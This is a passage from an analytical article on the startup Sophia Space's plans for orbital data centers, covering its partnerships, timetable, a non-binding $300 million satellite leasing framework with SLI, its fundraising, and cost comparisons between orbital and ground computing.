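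Moving software between satellites is relevant to the patent because work on its string of modules has to continue when one module fails. A useful report would give how long a job takes to restart elsewhere, how much work it loses and whether SOOS recovers after radiation upsets a processor. A test on six GPUs would still provide little evidence about congestion in a network with 10,000.

The trial tests no cooling hardware, and without tiles it can't show how SOOS manages heat across them. The April agreement was broader than the November announcement, which covered only software. In *Sophia To Collaborate With Kepler On Orbital Demonstration*, Norris described plans to demonstrate both software and hardware, and EconoTimes reports that the companies intended to demonstrate computing nodes in the last quarter of 2026.

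Two more agreements followed in the fall. Sophia Space (2026) announced on September 30 that it was working with Redwire, a space hardware manufacturer, on orbital data center infrastructure. Redwire owns the developer of MegaROSA, the unrolling solar array that the patent application cites. Its experience could help with unrolling the structure, which the Apex flight does not test. But an array that unrolls with thin solar cells would need substantial changes to carry processors, graphite and radiators.

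On October 20, Sophia Space (2026) announced an agreement with MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded defense research center, to research weather modeling in space. Under this type of contract, a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and facilities but doesn't pay its partner. The agreement isn't a customer order, but it may help the company find a use for its computers.

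### The timetable

Sophia Space's plans now include these steps:

| Date | Step | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Ground tests | Two tiles |
| November 2026 | First SOOS trial on Kepler's satellites | Software only |
| 2027, possibly early 2028 | Flight on Apex's Nova | One tile |
| 2028 | First sales and deliveries to customers | Single tiles or small racks |
| As early as 2028 | First launch under the SLI financing framework | Ten satellites planned in total |
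| 2029–2030 | Test of the end-to-end system | Four to six satellites |
| Early 2030s | Larger constellations and data centers | More tiles per satellite, eventually about 2,500 |

Sophia Space will first sell computers for other satellites and use the income to help develop its own data centers, an approach DeMillo calls "crawl, walk, run". GeekWire reported in February that customers who buy tiles will also pay to launch them, which spares the company one of the largest costs of a space business.

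The date of the first data center depends partly on what counts as one. Via Satellite reports that the company wants to deploy orbital data centers by 2030, while the SpaceNews article on the seed round puts the start of operations in the 2030s. If the four to six test satellites have 40 tiles each, together they will generate 41 to 62 kW, less than half of what SpaceX plans for a single AI1. They could reasonably count as a small data center for satellite data, but a megawatt system would require at least ten times as many tiles.

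### The $300 million framework with SLI

Equipment leasing is common in aviation and shipping but fairly new for satellites. Sophia Space (2026) announced on September 14 that it had set terms with SLI, an aerospace lessor, for $300 million to finance ten satellites. SLI's parent company, Libra Group, established the lessor in 2023.

According to Cosmic Log's *An unusual $300M deal aims to fund orbital computing*, Sophia Space would build the satellites and SLI would buy them. SLI would then lease them long-term to an end user, who would make fixed monthly or quarterly payments. Sophia Space and the end user would control the satellites and agree on who operates what.

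None of the $300 million is guaranteed. The companies have signed a non-binding letter of support and still have to negotiate the final contracts. Max Yergan, SLI's senior vice president for investments, told Cosmic Log that this is typical of large asset financings at such an early stage. If the contracts follow the framework, SLI will pay as Sophia Space reaches development and launch milestones. The last milestone is verifying that the network performs to agreed standards in orbit.

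SLI has gone further with other manufacturers. De Selding reports in *Finland’s ReOrbit sells its first 2 GEO-orbit satellites to leasing company SLI* that SLI agreed to buy two satellites from the Finnish company ReOrbit for 150 million euros. For Sophia Space, the letter is evidence that a specialized lender takes the idea seriously. The evidence would be much stronger if a customer with good credit had committed to the lease payments.

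The framework also moves up the company's schedule. In July, Alkalai expected four to six satellites in 2029 or 2030. Two months later, the first of ten was due to launch as early as 2028. The company hasn't said whether the ten replace the four to six. If the Apex flight slips to early 2028, Sophia Space would have to build much of the first leased satellite before it had a year of data from a tile. The milestone payments leave some of that risk with Sophia Space instead of SLI.

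### What a lease might cost

The average price is $30 million per satellite. A lessor recovers the price of an asset plus interest through equal yearly payments of

payment = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the yearly interest rate and n is the number of years. The companies haven't published a rate or a lease length. With 10% interest and a term of six years, about how long Sophia Space expects its hardware to last, each satellite would cost $6.9 million a year.

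The six-year term leaves out any resale value. Boyle (2026), in *Sophia Space and SLI set the terms for a $300M deal*, describes the plan as a long-term operating lease, which normally returns the asset to the lessor at the end. An aircraft lessor can lease an old plane again, but a satellite with worn-out electronics that is about to burn up in the atmosphere is worth almost nothing. The first lease therefore has to recover nearly the whole price.

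Suppose each satellite has 40 tiles with four Orins apiece. The yearly payment then comes to about $43,000 per Orin, or $4.90 an hour if it runs around the clock. On the ground, an Nvidia H100 rents for a few dollars an hour and reads its memory about 16 times as fast. If customers used the satellite only a tenth of the time, each hour of use would cost $49 per Orin.

Those prices are too high to compete for ordinary computing, but SLI is counting on customers whose data is already in space. Yergan named users in Earth observation, weather, disaster response and military surveillance, who collect more data than they can send down, and said "its value decays while it waits to be downlinked." A navy that wants to find a ship within minutes might readily pay $49 for an hour of computing. Alkalai told GeekWire that Sophia Space won't compete with data centers on the ground for the next 10 or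 20 years.

DeMillo, who is more ambitious about the longer-term market, told Payload that SpaceX will probably use most of its orbital computing itself, leaving room for a company that rents space and managed servers to anyone. This is plausible if SpaceX's own demand stays high. But if SpaceX ends up with more capacity than it needs, it could sell that capacity to the same customers, with the advantage of owning the rockets.

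### Money raised so far

Sophia Space had raised $22 million by June 2026, according to Sophia Space (2026). The rounds with published amounts total $20.5 million: $3.5 million in 2025, $10 million in February 2026 and $7 million in June. The remaining $1.5 million may come from smaller investments that the company didn't announce separately.

The June money came through SAFEs (simple agreements for future equity), in which investors pay now and receive shares later, usually at a price that depends on the next funding round. The investors included SparkLabs Group and EverGreen, a network of former Nvidia employees. Backing from people who know the chips is a favorable sign, but EverGreen exists to support AI startups and is not an independent judge of the cooling.

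The sum should cover much of the cost of one demonstration flight. Contrary Research lists Apex's GEO Aries at $13.5 million, which gives a rough idea of what a standardized bus can cost, although a Nova for low orbit has a different price. Ten satellites would cost far more, so the company needs the SLI deal, another large investment or substantial sales before it can build the constellation.

### Can orbit compete with the ground?

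The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimates that a 1 GW orbital data center would cost $170 billion, three times as much as an equivalent one on the ground. Launch would account for as much as 60% of the cost, according to w.media's *Sophia Space banks US$ 7 million as space compute race heats up* (2026).

Those numbers imply a ground cost of about $57 billion. Launch would cost up to $102 billion and everything else at least $68 billion, so even free launches wouldn't close the gap. The satellites also have to become cheaper to build, or save enough on running costs to make up the difference.

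The main saving is electricity, which costs a 1 GW data center on the ground about $0.6 billion a year at $70 per megawatt-hour. If Wood Mackenzie's figures cover only construction, free solar power would take 18 years to recover the remaining $11 billion, but Sophia Space expects to replace its hardware about every six years.

SoftBank founder Masayoshi Son made a broader version of this argument in June, saying that transport, maintenance and communication delays would cancel any savings. Son has a financial interest in the question because SoftBank is investing heavily in data centers on the ground, but Wood Mackenzie's numbers support the same conclusion.

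Wood Mackenzie's estimate of $102 billion for a gigawatt also implies a launch price of about $2,000 per kilogram, if the satellites weigh about 50 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, as the 100 kW satellites in Turyshev's model do. A full Falcon 9 costs roughly $4,000 per kilogram at its list price, so the estimate depends on a considerably cheaper rocket or a lighter satellite.

The launch price at which orbit matches the ground is

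break-even price = (G − H) ÷ m

G is the cost per kilowatt of a ground data center, including electricity for the satellite's lifetime. H is the cost per kilowatt of the orbital one, excluding launch, and m is its mass per kilowatt. Six years of electricity raise G from $57,000 to about $60,000. H is at least $68,000 based on Wood Mackenzie's figures, so the result is negative. The lower values of H in the table are assumptions about what mass production might achieve.

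| Cost per kilowatt without launch | Separate radiators, 50 kg/kW | Tiles with thin graphite, 44 kg/kW | Weightless cooling, 37.5 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68,000 | No break-even price | No break-even price | No break-even price |
| $50,000 | $200 per kg | $230 per kg | $270 per kg |
| $40,000 | $400 per kg | $450 per kg | $530 per kg |

Google's 2025 study for its Suncatcher project also arrived at about $200 per kilogram, a twentieth of the current Falcon 9 price, by a different method. It compared the yearly cost of launching a satellite with what a data center on the ground pays for electricity, and suggested that launch prices could fall to that level by the mid-2030s. The two results agree partly by luck, because the table's figure depends heavily on the assumed hardware cost.

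The table also shows how much improved cooling could reduce the cost. In Turyshev's model, the radiators weigh 12.5 kilograms per kilowatt, a quarter of the satellite's mass. If launch is 60% of the total cost, launching the radiators accounts for about 15%, or $25 billion of the $170 billion. Manufacturing them would add to this, but Wood Mackenzie's published figures don't list that cost separately.

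Tiles can't save the entire amount, because their graphite and aluminum add weight. With thin graphite, they would save about 6 kilograms per kilowatt and reduce the total cost by about $12 billion. The data center would still cost about 2.8 times as much as one on the ground. The thicker graphite that larger chips need would eliminate the weight saving.

DeMillo expects a larger benefit and told Via Satellite that most of a tile's power goes to computing, "rather than half going toward cooling." Tiles would let competitors cut their solar arrays nearly in half if they now spent half their electricity on cooling, but a pump that only circulates liquid uses power equal to about 1% of the heat it moves. In DeMillo's own earlier comparison, systems with heat pumps use 66–72% of their power for computing, which leaves at most 34% for cooling.

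Cooling could save more money by extending the life of the hardware than by reducing the weight of the radiators. If cooler chips and the absence of pumps let a satellite run for eight years instead of six, its construction and launch costs per year would fall by a quarter. However, the solar cells and batteries would also have to last eight years, and customers would have to want chips that old.
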